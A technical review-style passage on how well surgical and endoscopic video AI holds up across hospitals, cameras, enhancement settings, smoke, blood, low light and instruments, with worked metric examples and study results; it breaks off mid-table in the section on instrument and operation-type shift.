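# Robustness of surgical video AI across hospitals, patients, instruments and devices

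## Surgical video models and distribution shift

Surgical video models are machine-learning systems that use video of an operation to identify which stage the surgeon has reached, where the instruments are, which structure is which, or whether a safety step is complete. Most are built for minimally invasive surgery, in which surgeons operate through small openings while watching the inside of the body through a camera. Because this surgery already uses a camera, a model can use the video without extra equipment in the operating room. Developers want to use these models to index video archives, schedule operating rooms, train surgeons and, more ambitiously, warn surgeons during operations.

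A model learns from labelled videos from particular hospitals, cameras, surgeons and patients. Its accuracy often drops on video recorded under different conditions. Researchers call the difference between the training data and the data the model is later used on *distribution shift*. A *domain* is data from one set of conditions, such as one hospital, camera system or type of operation.

### The tasks

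The field's standard example is laparoscopic cholecystectomy, the removal of the gallbladder with hand-held instruments. *How to "train" a surgeon?* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) combines eleven public datasets into one benchmark, and four of them come from this operation.

*Phase recognition* means naming the stage of the operation at each moment. *EndoNet* (Twinanda, Shehata and colleagues, 2016) introduced Cholec80, which researchers still use. It contains videos of 80 gallbladder operations from the University Hospital of Strasbourg. Its seven phases are preparation, dissection of Calot's triangle (the small region where the gallbladder's duct and artery run), clipping and cutting, gallbladder dissection, packaging, cleaning and coagulation, and retraction.

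*Instrument segmentation* marks the pixels that belong to surgical instruments. Presence detection is a simpler task that only lists which instruments are in view. *Anatomy recognition* labels organs, ducts and vessels, often pixel by pixel. In *RobustSurg*, Ali, Richards and colleagues (2025) treat instruments and anatomy as one problem of dividing the whole scene into meaningful regions. Small tissue structures are especially hard to recognize. *CasCVS-Net* (2026) describes the cystic plate and the hepatocystic triangle, which both matter for safety, as rare in the data and difficult to locate.

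Those two structures matter because of the *Critical View of Safety* (CVS), a check that surgeons should complete before they cut the gallbladder's duct and artery. *When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) lists its three criteria: the hepatocystic triangle is cleared of fat and fibrous tissue, the lower third of the gallbladder is separated from the cystic plate, and exactly two structures enter the gallbladder. The check is meant to prevent bile duct injury, which happens in roughly 0.3 to 0.7% of these operations, according to *CasCVS-Net*. A CVS model usually predicts each criterion separately.

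*SurgGraph* (2026) arranges such tasks in a hierarchy, with instruments and tissue at the bottom, phases and actions above them, and CVS and skill assessment, which draw on all the lower levels, at the top. General-purpose models that process both images and text have performed poorly at most levels. Zhang and colleagues tested 17 of them, and the best identified the phase correctly 24.8% of the time, less than the 29.9% that would come from always answering with the most common phase. The only two proprietary models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were small, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

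### From camera to output

The surgical video pipeline described by Twinanda and colleagues keeps one of the 25 frames that the camera records each second. A convolutional neural network, which learns visual patterns from labelled images, turns each frame into a list of numbers called features. In EndoNet, the same network also estimates which of seven instruments are present, and these estimates are added to the features. A classifier then converts the features into a confidence for each phase. Because this process treats each frame separately, the output would flicker. A temporal model, here a hierarchical hidden Markov model, has learned how phases tend to follow one another and uses this to smooth the sequence. Later systems replaced the parts with newer networks but kept the same sequence of steps.

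A model has an easier task when it processes a finished recording than when it runs during surgery, because a recording lets it use future frames as well as past ones.

A CVS check must also make a decision. In the system of Xiang and colleagues, a network reads one frame per second over the 90 seconds before the first clip and estimates the probability that each criterion is met. The system multiplies the three probabilities into one score and takes the lowest score from the last three seconds, so that a single high-scoring frame cannot confirm the CVS. It confirms the CVS if this lowest score ever reaches a threshold. Distribution shift can affect every stage, because the network has learned how frames look, a temporal model has learned the order of events, and the threshold suits the scores seen during calibration.

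### Scoring a prediction

The usual measures all start from the same counts. For one class, such as the clipping phase, a true positive (TP) is a frame that the model correctly labels as clipping, a false positive (FP) is a frame it wrongly labels as clipping, a false negative (FN) is a clipping frame it misses, and a true negative (TN) is a non-clipping frame it does not label as clipping.

Suppose a video of an operation has 1,000 frames, 40 of which show clipping. The model finds 10 of them, misses 30, and mislabels 10 other frames as clipping.

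| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all frames | 960 / 1,000 = 0.96 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 10 / 20 = 0.50 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 10 / 40 = 0.25 |
| F1 score | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.33 |
| IoU | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 10 / 50 = 0.20 |
| Dice | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 20 / 60 = 0.33 |

Accuracy is 96%, but F1 is 0.33. A model that never output "clipping" would also be 96% accurate, but it would have zero recall on that phase, when a mistake could injure the patient.

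F1 and Dice use the same formula. Researchers usually compute F1 over frames and Dice over pixels, to compare a predicted region with the true one. Intersection over union (IoU) is stricter, but it always ranks a pair of predictions the same way as Dice, because Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). Phase recognition papers such as *LRTD* (2020) and *SurgicalMamba* (2026) also use IoU, under the name Jaccard. When a model outputs probabilities, researchers often vary the threshold, plot precision against recall and take the area under the curve. The average of this area over classes is the mean average precision (mAP).

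Real results show a milder version of the same gap. *Shifted Window Temporal Transformer for YOLO-Guided Phase Recognition in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy Surgery* (2026) reports 92% accuracy on Cholec80 and a macro F1, the plain average over the seven phases, of 0.86. F1 was 0.95 for dissection of Calot's triangle but only 0.73 for cleaning and coagulation. The gap was starker in the CVS test of Zhang and colleagues, where InternVL2.5-8B reached 71.2% accuracy by giving the most common score for each criterion every time. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was exactly zero.

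Papers average these scores differently, some within each video first and some within each phase, so *MoSFormer* (2025) had to recalculate a rival's published scores to compare them with its own. A single score can also miss what a surgeon cares about. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two outlines of a gallbladder with the same Dice score of 0.82, although only one follows the organ's edge.

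### Four things that can change

A model trained on separately labelled frames can learn only what is in their joint distribution p(x, y), which describes how often each image x occurs with each label y. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) defines dataset shift as a mismatch between the training and test distributions caused by outside factors, such as different patients or different ways of acquiring the images. Since p(x, y) = p(x) p(y given x) = p(y) p(x given y), we can ask which factor has changed.

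The images may change, which is a shift in p(x). Ali and colleagues plotted the colour intensities of datasets from several hospitals and found clearly different distributions. In *Domain Generalization for Endoscopic Image Segmentation by Disentangling Style-Content Information*, Teevno, Martinez-Garcia-Peña and colleagues (2024) trained a standard network to outline polyps in gut endoscopy images taken under white light. Its IoU fell from 0.81 under white light to 0.64 under narrow-band light, which brings out blood vessels. The narrow-band test used 42 images, and the polyps in them may have differed as well as the light. In principle a pure change in p(x) is the mildest kind of shift, because the right answer for any given image stays the same. But a network learns to approximate the right answer only for images like those it trained on, and Castro and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees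 its performance on variations missing from the training data.

Class frequencies, p(y), may change. In the data of Twinanda and colleagues, clipping and cutting lasted 168 seconds on average in Strasbourg and 390 seconds in a set of seven operations from Munich. This matters even if clipping looks identical in both places. Suppose a frame is five times as likely to be blurry during clipping as at other times. By Bayes' rule, a blurry frame has a 21% chance of showing clipping if clipping makes up 5% of frames, and a 56% chance if it makes up 20%, so the best guess changes from "not clipping" to "clipping". If the new frequencies are known, reweighting can correct for the change.

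The definition of a label may also change, so that the same image should receive a different y. Cholec80 and HeiChole, a later gallbladder dataset from three German hospitals, are an unusually clear example. In Cholec80, Twinanda and colleagues counted an instrument as present only if at least half of its tip was visible. In HeiChole, Wagner, Müller-Stich and colleagues (2021, *Comparative Validation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Surgical Workflow and Skill Analysis*) kept counting it after the tip had disappeared and only the shaft remained visible. A grasper with only its shaft in the frame can therefore be "absent" in Cholec80 and "present" in HeiChole, and a model that has learned the Cholec80 rule perfectly will be scored as wrong on such frames in HeiChole.

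In *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026) consider a change in p(y given x) the most severe form of shift, since the function the model learned is now wrong. More unlabelled images will not reveal the new function, so somebody has to relabel the data or reconcile the label definitions. Even within one dataset, a different panel of raters would have produced somewhat different labels. In the CVS data that Xiang and colleagues used, three experts rated each video, and one of the three passed 135 of the 495 videos (27%) that the reference standard counted as failures.

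Finally, the order of events may change. This shift is specific to video, and a distribution over single frames does not capture it. For example, two teams' operations might contain the same phases, with the same durations and appearance, except that one team packs the gallbladder into a bag before the final cleaning and the other cleans first. The frame-level distribution p(x, y) is then identical for both teams, but a temporal model that has learned the first team's sequence will bias its predictions toward the wrong phase on the second team's videos. Wagner and colleagues note that the phases in HeiChole do not necessarily follow a fixed order. They counted 250 phase transitions in 33 operations, whereas a single pass through all seven phases in each operation would have given 198.

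### Shortcuts

Distribution shift does more damage because networks rely on cues that surgeons don't use. Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors on the training data, and the network can learn any cue that helps. A cue that works in the training data for accidental reasons is called a *shortcut*.

If the surgeon who most reliably achieves the critical view of safety (CVS) at one hospital uses a scope that gives a yellowish picture, a model trained there may learn to associate yellow with a good CVS score. It could then overrate a trainee who uses a yellowish scope at another hospital. A constant colour cast cannot distinguish phases within an operation, so phase recognition models are more likely to rely on a team's habits, such as always rinsing the field just before clipping.

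Such cues can be too faint for people to see. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. They assigned each class of object one of 22 JPEG compression settings and varied how often a photograph received its class's setting instead of a random one. As the link between class and compression grew stronger, accuracy rose on test photographs compressed by the same scheme. On the original test photographs, a weak link did no noticeable harm, but a strong one reduced accuracy. The networks also became better at telling camera makes apart, although the researchers had manipulated only the compression. These were not surgical images, so the size of the effect in an operating room is unknown, but the mechanism requires only a correlation between label and equipment. Testing on new operations from the training hospital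 gives false reassurance because the shortcut still works there and raises the score.

Reinke and colleagues illustrate the danger with a bleeding detector whose training videos show suction devices only when there is bleeding. The detector learns to find the device instead of the blood, so it fails when a surgeon uses suction for another purpose or when blood appears before anyone uses suction. *Mitigating Biases in Surgical Operating Rooms with Geometry* (2025) describes networks for a related task, recognising staff in footage from operating room cameras. These networks relied on street shoes and eyewear because surgical gowns hid nearly everything else.

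Shortcuts are sometimes hard to distinguish from sound cues. Twinanda and colleagues deliberately fed instrument estimates into phase recognition, which is reasonable because a clip applier is evidence of clipping at any hospital. A suction device is weaker evidence of the cleaning phase, because teams differ in when they use it. Researchers cannot tell from one hospital's data which cues will hold at others.

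### Frames within operations within hospitals

Surgical data are nested, with each frame belonging to an operation on one patient, each operation to a surgeon, and each surgeon to a hospital. *MoSFormer* reports that Cholec80 operations last 39 minutes on average, which comes to about 187,000 frames at one frame per second. Those frames come from 80 operations by 13 surgeons at a single hospital. They can help a model learn what a grasper looks like, but not how hospitals differ. Neighbouring frames are also nearly identical, so error bars that treat them as independent are too narrow.

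Nesting also means that a change of hospital usually changes many things at once. In the HeiChole data of Wagner and colleagues, Heidelberg University Hospital recorded its 15 operations with a Karl Storz camera at 960 × 540 pixels and 25 frames per second. Salem Hospital (15 operations) and the hospital in Sinsheim (3) used a Richard Wolf camera, mostly at 1920 × 1080 pixels and 50 frames per second. Instrument brands also differed between the hospitals, as presumably did surgeons and patients. If a model does worse at Salem than at Heidelberg, researchers cannot tell from the data which of these differences is responsible. Comparing Salem with Sinsheim would be more informative because they share a camera, but three operations are too few for that comparison. To isolate one cause, researchers have to change one thing and hold the rest constant, for example by altering the picture while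 the operation stays the same.

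## Cameras, image processing, smoke, blood and light

Researchers can change only the picture by processing one stored frame in several ways, or by filming the same scene with and without smoke. Much of the evidence comes from diagnostic endoscopy, in which a doctor examines the gut through a flexible scope, and only some comes from surgery.

### From light source to stored frame

A lamp outside the body sends light through the scope to the tissue, and systems differ in how they produce colour from it. The Pentax EPK-i senses white light directly, while the Olympus systems studied in *Reduced detection rate of artificial intelligence in images* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) combine three colours of light collected through filters, so their pictures differ visibly in colour. Because the light comes from close to the lens, nearby tissue is bright, distant tissue is dark and wet surfaces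 glare. One frame is therefore often overexposed in one part and underexposed in another (García-Vega, Espinosa and colleagues, 2022, *Multi-Scale Structural-aware Exposure Correction for Endoscopic Imaging*). Overexposed pixels sit at their maximum value, and no later processing can recover the tissue texture there.

The lens determines the viewing angle and makes straight lines look slightly curved. Poor focus or a moving camera blurs the image, averaging neighbouring pixels and weakening thin edges first.

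Camera sensors, which turn light into numbers, differ in resolution and noise. Noise matters most when there is little light. A pixel that collects N photons on average fluctuates by about √N, so its signal-to-noise ratio is also about √N. A quarter of the light therefore gives half the ratio. The camera can amplify a weak signal to brighten the picture, but this amplifies the noise too. The noise appears as grain, which *Benchmarking Robustness of Endoscopic Depth Estimation with Synthetically Corrupted Data* (2024) lists among the common faults of endoscopic images.

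The video processor then applies white balance, multiplying the red, green and blue values by separate factors so that a white object looks white under that lamp. It also adjusts contrast, saturation and sharpness. Manufacturers sell some of these adjustments as enhancement settings, which make fine patterns easier for a doctor to see. *Gastrointestinal endoscopic image style transfer using EndoStyle* (Troya, Kafetzis and colleagues, 2026) also lists colour depth, light intensity and dynamic range as differences between systems.

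Recordings often have borders with patient details, and the camera image inside them varies in shape and position, which *Advancing artificial intelligence applicability in endoscopy through source-agnostic camera signal extraction* describes as harmful to AI performance. Developers then shrink and compress the video. *A novel high accuracy model for automatic surgical workflow recognition*, a study of keyhole hernia repair, re-encoded every video at 25 frames per second and scaled it to a width of 480 pixels. If the original was 1,920 pixels wide, a metal clip 12 pixels across would shrink to 3 pixels.

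Compression seems to be the least worrying stage, at least at ordinary strengths. *On the Impact of Lossy Image and Video Compression* (Poyser, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon, 2020) tested networks on five general vision tasks, including segmentation and action recognition. Performance fell significantly only below a JPEG quality of 15%, or above a setting of 40 for H.264 video, where higher numbers mean heavier compression and a common encoder defaults to 23. Retraining on compressed images recovered much of the loss in some cases. *Long-term performance assessment of fully automatic biomedical glottis segmentation*, which covers two years of high-speed video of the larynx, reports that lossy compression did not affect the network that outlined the gap between the vocal folds. Neither result concerns a structure as subtle as a half-dissected cystic duct, so a hospital that stores its archive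 at a very low bitrate should still check whether compression affects performance.

### How altered pixels disturb learned features

The first layer of a convolutional network consists of small filters. Each computes a weighted sum of neighbouring pixels, r = Σ wᵢxᵢ, and outputs max(0, r − t), where the weights w and the threshold t are learned in training. Suppose a filter subtracts the pixels on one side of an edge from those on the other, and its threshold is 10. If a faint boundary between two tissues gives r = 12 in the training images, the filter outputs 2. A different image processor that lowers contrast by 20% reduces r to 9.6 and the output to zero, so later layers receive no signal of the boundary from this filter. A processor that raises contrast by 50% increases r to 18 and the output to 8, four times the value in training. Sensor noise that was previously below the threshold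 may then exceed it too.

Adding the same amount of brightness to every pixel would not change this filter's output, because its weights sum to zero. A change in white balance can change a filter's output, even where there is no edge. For example, a filter that subtracts green from red gives 100 for a pixel with red 200 and green 100. If the new system multiplies red by 0.9 and green by 1.1, the same tissue gives 180 − 110 = 70. Many networks contain normalisation layers that rescale features, but the usual kind, batch normalisation, applies averages stored during training and so does not adjust to a new camera.

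These disturbances can shift the scores of all images up or down together, so that a threshold chosen on the old images is now in the wrong place. They can also change the order of the scores, so that some healthy images score above diseased ones. Three measures help to tell these effects apart. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of negative cases that the model correctly calls negative. Both depend on the threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so it does not depend on the threshold. If only the threshold is wrong, AUC stays the same while sensitivity and specificity move in opposite directions.

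### Enhancement settings

Jong, Kusters and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of standard enhancement settings of endoscopy systems on performance*, isolated one stage of this chain. They trained two systems with the same standard convolutional network. The first detects early cancerous change in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the lower gullet has altered. It used 6,223 white-light images of 906 patients from 11 centres. The second judges whether small polyps in the bowel are neoplastic, meaning that they are abnormal growths that may become cancer. It used 3,288 narrow-band light images of 969 patients from eight Dutch hospitals.

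All the images came from one model of Olympus processor, which offers two types of enhancement, A and B, at eight strengths each. Both raise contrast and sharpness, but B does so more subtly and for finer patterns. The great majority of the Barrett's images had setting A5, and the polyp images had A3 or A5. The researchers split the data by patient and chose each decision threshold on images with the original settings. They then used proprietary software to convert every test image to all 16 settings, so the 16 versions of each image differed only in processing.

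| System and measure | Original settings | Range over 16 settings | Range after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett's, sensitivity | 90% | 83–92% | 89–91% |
| Barrett's, specificity | 89% | 84–91% | 90–91% |
| Polyps, sensitivity | 79% | 78–85% | 78–80% |
| Polyps, specificity | 63% | 45–63% | 55–63% |

At worst, the polyp system wrongly called 55% of the harmless polyps neoplastic, compared with 37% at the original settings. The last column shows results for versions retrained with added copies of the training images in every setting. After retraining, three of the four measures varied significantly less across settings. Polyp specificity also varied less, but that could be chance (P = 0.19).

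A5 and A3 are moderate settings, and systems trained at the extremes did worse. A Barrett's system trained only on A8, the strongest version of type A, had a sensitivity between 66% and 89%, depending on the test setting. A polyp system trained only on B1 had a specificity between 31% and 61%. Jong and colleagues report that hospital technicians usually choose the setting once and leave it, and that many doctors don't know which one they have. The same model could therefore give different results in two rooms of the same hospital.

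A follow-up study suggests that much of this loss may come from a misplaced threshold. In *Evaluation of an improved computer-aided detection system for Barrett’s neoplasia*, Jong, van Eijck van Heslinga and colleagues (2025) ran an older and a newer Barrett's system on 396 images in all 16 settings. For the older system, the interquartile range across settings was 81% to 94% for sensitivity and 68% to 78% for specificity, but only 88% to 91% for AUC. This suggests that the system ranked the images about equally well across settings, but that the best cut-off shifted. If so, choosing a new threshold for each setting would recover a good part of the loss without retraining. The newer system was steadier on all three measures. Its training images included every enhancement setting, but it also had more data, better pretraining and a larger network, so the comparison does not show which of these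 changes made it steadier.

### Older systems, newer systems and other makers

Replacing the whole endoscope system changes every stage at once. In an early demonstration, Tamaki, Sonoyama and colleagues (2016) printed a picture of a polyp on paper and filmed the sheet with two generations of Olympus equipment from about the same distance, as reported in *Domain Adaptation with L2 constraints for classifying images from different endoscope systems*. The two images looked different, and they list resolution, sharpness, brightness and viewing angle among the properties that can vary even between systems from the same manufacturer.

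To measure the effect of such differences, Park and colleagues collected stomach examinations at one hospital in Seoul, recorded with two generations of Olympus processor (the CV-260SL and the newer CV-290) and with the Pentax EPK-i. The capture card, storage and image size were the same for all three. A network trained to name the system confused the two Olympus generations in 107 of 7,616 Olympus images, and never confused Pentax with Olympus. A network can therefore easily learn to recognise the device from its images, which makes the shortcuts described earlier possible.

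Three more networks, each trained on one system, learned to recognise images of the junction between oesophagus and stomach. The network trained on the older Olympus had an F1 of 0.92 on its own system, 0.76 on Pentax and 0.70 on the newer Olympus. The network trained on the newer Olympus had an F1 of 0.87 on its own system, 0.88 on the older Olympus and 0.60 on Pentax. The loss between two systems therefore depended on which one the network was trained on, and a shared manufacturer did not guarantee a small loss. Accuracy again hid nearly all of this, as the network with an F1 of 0.60 was still 93.6% accurate.

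The patients also differed between systems. Only 8 of the 174 test cases from the newer Olympus had a normal junction, compared with 190 of 236 from the older one, so some of the drop on the newer system may come from disease. Park and colleagues also used a generative network to make test images from one system look like those from another, without changing the patient. This raised the F1 scores from 0.70 to 0.84 and from 0.60 to 0.90, so appearance must explain most of the loss. Imtiaz and Iakovidis (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Harmonization for Robust Endoscopic Image Analysis*, reach a similar conclusion after simply matching the colour statistics of one polyp dataset to another.

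However, matching the style of training images to the test processor does not improve every measure. Troya and colleagues trained a polyp detector with extra images restyled in this way. On two test sets from different Olympus processors, false alarms fell by 43% and 41%, but correct detections also fell, by 17% and 12%. Most of the extra images contained no polyp, which probably made the detector less likely to flag polyps. On the first test set, the precision-recall curves with and without the extra images nearly coincided, so the images again mainly changed the operating point.

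The person holding the scope also affects the image. In *Challenges in Implementing Endoscopic Artificial Intelligence*, Jong, Jaspers and colleagues (2025) picked a high-, a moderate- and a low-quality video frame of the same spot in each of 117 patients. The poorer frames had mucus, blur, bad lighting or a poorly expanded oesophagus. A Barrett's detector trained on 1,102 clean expert images had a sensitivity of 85% on the high-quality frames, 62% on the moderate ones and 47% on the low-quality ones. Specificity rose from 67% to 83%, so the threshold explains part of the lost sensitivity. But AUC also fell from 83% to 71%, which means the detector ranked cases less accurately on poor frames, a problem the enhancement settings did not cause.

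Training on about 12,000 more varied video frames from the same patients raised AUC on the poor frames to 76%. Pretraining on five million endoscopic images also raised it to 76%, but improved AUC on the good frames even more, so the gap between good and poor frames grew. A newer architecture alone reduced AUC on the poor frames to 64%. All three changes together raised it to 85%.

### What carries over to surgery

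Surgical cameras have the same chain of lamp, lens, sensor, processor and recorder, so the mechanism should carry over, but the size of the effect may differ. A Barrett's detector depends on faint differences of colour and texture within one kind of tissue, which contrast and sharpness settings alter. A steel grasper has a strong outline that should remain clear after a modest change in processing. CVS models have to distinguish cleared tissue from tissue still covered by thin fat, so they are probably affected more like the Barrett's detector, although these studies did not test a CVS model.

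A puff of smoke lasts a few seconds, so a phase recognition model may be able to identify the phase from the frames before and after it. But a processor setting affects every frame of an operation alike, so a temporal model cannot average out its effect.

Diagnostic endoscopy also offers little evidence on smoke and heavy bleeding, which are routine in surgery because surgeons cut and seal tissue with heated instruments. Comparing smoky with clear frames from real operations would be misleading. Smoke appears when a heated instrument touches tissue, so smoky frames also differ from clear ones in which instrument is in view, where it is and how it is being used.

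### Replaying one movement under five conditions

In *SegSTRONG-C*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a da Vinci surgical robot, which can record and repeat its arm movements, to film the same motion under different conditions. They steered two instruments by hand in front of animal tissue, recorded the trajectory and replayed it several times on camera. One replay was clean. For the others, they changed the background tissue, switched on a fog machine, added fake blood or turned down the camera light. The instruments are therefore in the same place in corresponding frames, and only the condition differs. Because the changes are physical, the footage also includes their side effects, such as the extra noise in a dim picture.

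The replay also solves the labelling problem. The team filmed each trajectory once more against a black background, where the instruments stand out, outlined them with a segmentation model, and had people correct the model's mistakes. The same outlines apply to every condition, so an instrument's true outline is known even where blood or fog hides it. An annotator working from ordinary video could not outline the hidden parts with the same confidence.

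The dataset has 17 trajectories, each with 300 frames from the left lens of the stereo camera and 300 from the right. Eleven clean trajectories are for training, three for validation and three for testing. The task is instrument segmentation. Ding and colleagues trained six standard networks on clean frames only, five times each with different random starts. They also tested versions of the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a foundation model, meaning a large model pretrained on broad data and usable for many tasks. SAM2 and SAM3 outline and track whatever a user indicates. Here the researchers took points from the correct outlines as prompts, and they also tried SAM3 with a written description of surgical tools. These are the average Dice scores for a selection of the models:

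| Model | Clean | New background | Fake blood | Smoke | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet++ | 0.970 | 0.946 | 0.931 | 0.866 | 0.782 |
| nnU-Net | 0.970 | 0.945 | 0.752 | 0.884 | 0.678 |
| Mask2Former | 0.958 | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.867 | 0.741 |
| SegFormer | 0.935 | 0.903 | 0.710 | 0.812 | 0.797 |
| SAM2, point prompts | 0.891 | 0.919 | 0.858 | 0.730 | 0.463 |
| SAM3, point prompts | 0.900 | 0.859 | 0.860 | 0.815 | 0.576 |
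| SAM3, text prompt | 0.613 | 0.445 | 0.512 | 0.405 | 0.002 |

Changing the tissue behind the instruments reduced the trained networks' performance only slightly. Low light was the worst condition for most models. Performance on clean frames was a poor predictor of performance in the other conditions. UNet++ and nnU-Net were indistinguishable on clean frames but 18 points apart on frames with blood, and SegFormer was weaker than both on clean frames but outperformed them in low light.

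Broad pretraining did not make the SAM models robust either. With point prompts, they handled blood better than most of the trained networks, but their performance dropped far more in low light. With text prompts, they found almost nothing in low light and did badly even on clean frames. SurgSAM2, a version of SAM2 fine-tuned on other surgical data, did worse than plain SAM2 in every condition except low light, where it scored 0.486. Ding and colleagues suspect that its earlier surgical data were too unlike these scenes.

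Models sometimes mistook whitish, translucent smoke for an instrument, which gave false positives. Blood covered parts of the instruments and caused false negatives, and low light caused both kinds of error. Accuracy fell more for the instruments' outlines than for their areas. The share of the predicted and true outlines that lie within five pixels of each other fell from 0.980 to 0.672 for UNet++ in low light.

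### Unfamiliar pictures and lost information

A model may fail in smoke because it has never encountered smoke, or because the smoke hides what it needs. The remedy depends on which it is. More varied training can help with the first problem, while the second calls for a better picture. Ding and colleagues separated them by retraining UNet++ and Mask2Former with degraded frames and testing again. The total loss then splits into two parts:

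clean score − degraded score = (retrained score − degraded score) + (clean score − retrained score)

The first bracket is the loss that training on all conditions together removes. The second is the loss that remains, which is a rough upper limit on the loss from missing information. The shares in this table are calculated from the Dice scores after that training.

| Model and condition | Trained on clean frames | Trained on all conditions | Share of loss recovered |
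|---|---|---|---|
| UNet++, blood | 0.931 | 0.966 | 89% |
| UNet++, smoke | 0.866 | 0.969 | 99% |
| UNet++, low light | 0.782 | 0.941 | 84% |
| Mask2Former, blood | 0.750 | 0.938 | 90% |
| Mask2Former, smoke | 0.867 | 0.952 | 94% |
| Mask2Former, low light | 0.741 | 0.910 | 78% |

Smoke and blood lowered scores largely because they were unfamiliar to the models. The 89% for UNet++ with blood is uncertain, since its score initially fell by only 0.04 and varied by about as much between training runs. Training also removed most of the drop in score from low light, but more of it remained than for smoke and blood, as would be expected if dimming hides faint edges in noise.

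Missing information does not explain all of the remainder. Mask2Former scored 0.865 on low-light images when trained on low-light frames alone. Adding the other conditions to the training data raised its score on the same images to 0.910, so the images already contained the information needed for the improvement.

Degraded frames amounting to 20% of the clean training set were enough to close the gap for smoke, while closing it for blood took about 80%. Training on smoky frames also improved results with blood and in low light. A hospital could hardly collect such matched sets from patients, and labelling them would be harder than it was with the robot.

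### Augmentation, pretraining and model size

*Augmentation* is a cheaper substitute, in which developers alter the training images so that the model learns to tolerate the change. All the trained networks above had general augmentation, a standard set of automatic changes to colour, contrast and geometry. Without it, UNet++ fell from 0.866 to 0.678 in smoke and from 0.782 to 0.525 in low light, and it also scored lower on clean frames. Ding and colleagues then added imitations of the test conditions, using random red ellipses for blood, computer-generated clouds for smoke, and reduced brightness and contrast for low light. This raised UNet++'s score to 0.942 in smoke and 0.850 in low light. Its score with blood hardly changed, but Mask2Former's, which had more room to improve, rose from 0.750 to 0.840.

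Pretraining on general images also helped, though unevenly. Without it, UNet++'s score fell from 0.931 to 0.813 with blood and from 0.782 to 0.614 in low light, but barely changed with smoke. Mask2Former could not learn the task without pretraining and scored 0.308 in every condition. Ding and colleagues also varied the size of the backbone, the feature-extracting part of the network, from 18 to 152 layers for UNet++ and from "tiny" to "large" for Mask2Former, and found that larger backbones were not reliably more robust.

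Ten teams also entered a competition on the same data, training on clean frames only. Of the two strongest, one trained a generative network on real laparoscopic images to add smoke to clean frames, and scored 0.966 in smoke. The other combined simulated fog, darkness and obstructions with estimated depth, and had the best score with blood, 0.942. Both scored above 0.90 in low light, though the first had not darkened its training images. Another team darkened its training images and added a separate network to clean up the picture, but scored only 0.537 in low light. Simulating a condition in training is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score in that condition. Each team had a single run, so small differences between them mean little.

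The organisers had announced smoke, blood and low light in advance, and the teams designed for them. Their scores show what is possible when developers know which problems to expect, but are much weaker evidence of how the methods would handle a smeared lens or an unlisted fault. The scenes were also mock-ups, in which the instruments moved in free space without cutting anything and the smoke was theatrical fog. All three test trajectories came from one arrangement of camera and robot, and the reported error ranges cover only the random variation between training runs or prompts, so it is unknown how much the scores would change in a fourth scene.

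Ding and colleagues checked their conclusions on real surgery by training a network to draw boxes around the instruments in CholecTrack20, a set of gallbladder surgery videos with natural smoke and bleeding. The network's mAP was 0.761 over all test frames and 0.738 on frames with both blood and smoke, a much smaller drop than on the robot. The training videos already contained both. Without general augmentation, the two figures fell to 0.615 and 0.497. Augmentation with imitation blood and smoke raised the overall mAP slightly, but on frames with smoke alone the gain was only 0.002, well within the variation between runs.

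## Instruments, types of operation and surgical approach

A different brand of forceps, a different organ or the use of a robot can make surgical video differ from a model's training data, even when the picture is sharp and the camera is one used in training. These changes affect the scene itself, so matching the colours of two cameras cannot undo them.

### What a model learns along with an instrument

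A segmentation network's output for each pixel depends on a patch of the image around that pixel. Training makes the network rely on whatever in the patch helps separate instrument from background. Metallic shine is one cue, but wet tissue also produces glare, so the surroundings help too. As a simplified example, suppose a network trained on bowel surgery gives a pixel 3 points for metallic shine, 2 for a straight edge between grey and yellow fat, and 2 for lying on a line from the lower right of the frame. It labels the pixel as instrument if the total is at least 5. A grasper in bowel surgery scores 7 and a patch of glare scores 3, so the network labels both correctly. In gallbladder surgery, the same grasper may lie against dark red liver and enter from another side. It then scores only 3, the same as glare, and the network misses it.

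The network also learns the usual viewing angle. Surgeons place the ports, the small openings for camera and instruments, to suit the organ, so instruments tend to appear at similar angles and distances within one type of operation. A convolutional filter responds the same way to a pattern anywhere in the frame, but not if the pattern is rotated or enlarged. New port positions can therefore reduce accuracy even if the tissue and instruments look the same.

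Instruments also differ between brands, and training images of a single model of forceps don't show which of its details all forceps share. *Segmentation of Surgical Instruments for Minimally-Invasive Robot-Assisted Procedures* (2020) describes a network trained on the instruments of one surgical robot, MediView. The network performed much worse on the instruments of the da Vinci robot, which differ in shape, texture and colour. However, brand was not the only change, because each training image contained one instrument, always with the same type of tip, while the da Vinci images often contained several instruments of various types.

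### Changing one factor at a time

*Limited generalizability of single deep neural network for surgical instrument segmentation* (Kitaguchi, Fujino and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to measure such effects separately. It used 5,238 images from 128 laparoscopic operations at five institutions. The training set had 4,074 images from 85 colorectal resections, in which surgeons remove part of the bowel, all filmed with one Olympus camera system. A network pretrained on everyday photographs learned to outline and distinguish three instruments: ultrasonic shears, an electrocautery device and one model of grasping forceps.

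The researchers then tested the network on new operations under the same conditions, and on three sets that each changed one factor. One set came from other camera systems. Another contained three forceps-like instruments with slightly different tips, which the network was supposed to recognise as the forceps it was trained on. The last came from operations on the stomach, gallbladder and liver. All results are averages over five training runs. The mAP counts an instrument as found only if the IoU between its predicted and true outlines is above 0.75.

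| Test condition | Operations | Images | mAP | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 10 | 369 | 0.941 | 0.887 |
| Stryker camera | 2 | 40 | 0.893 | 0.608 |
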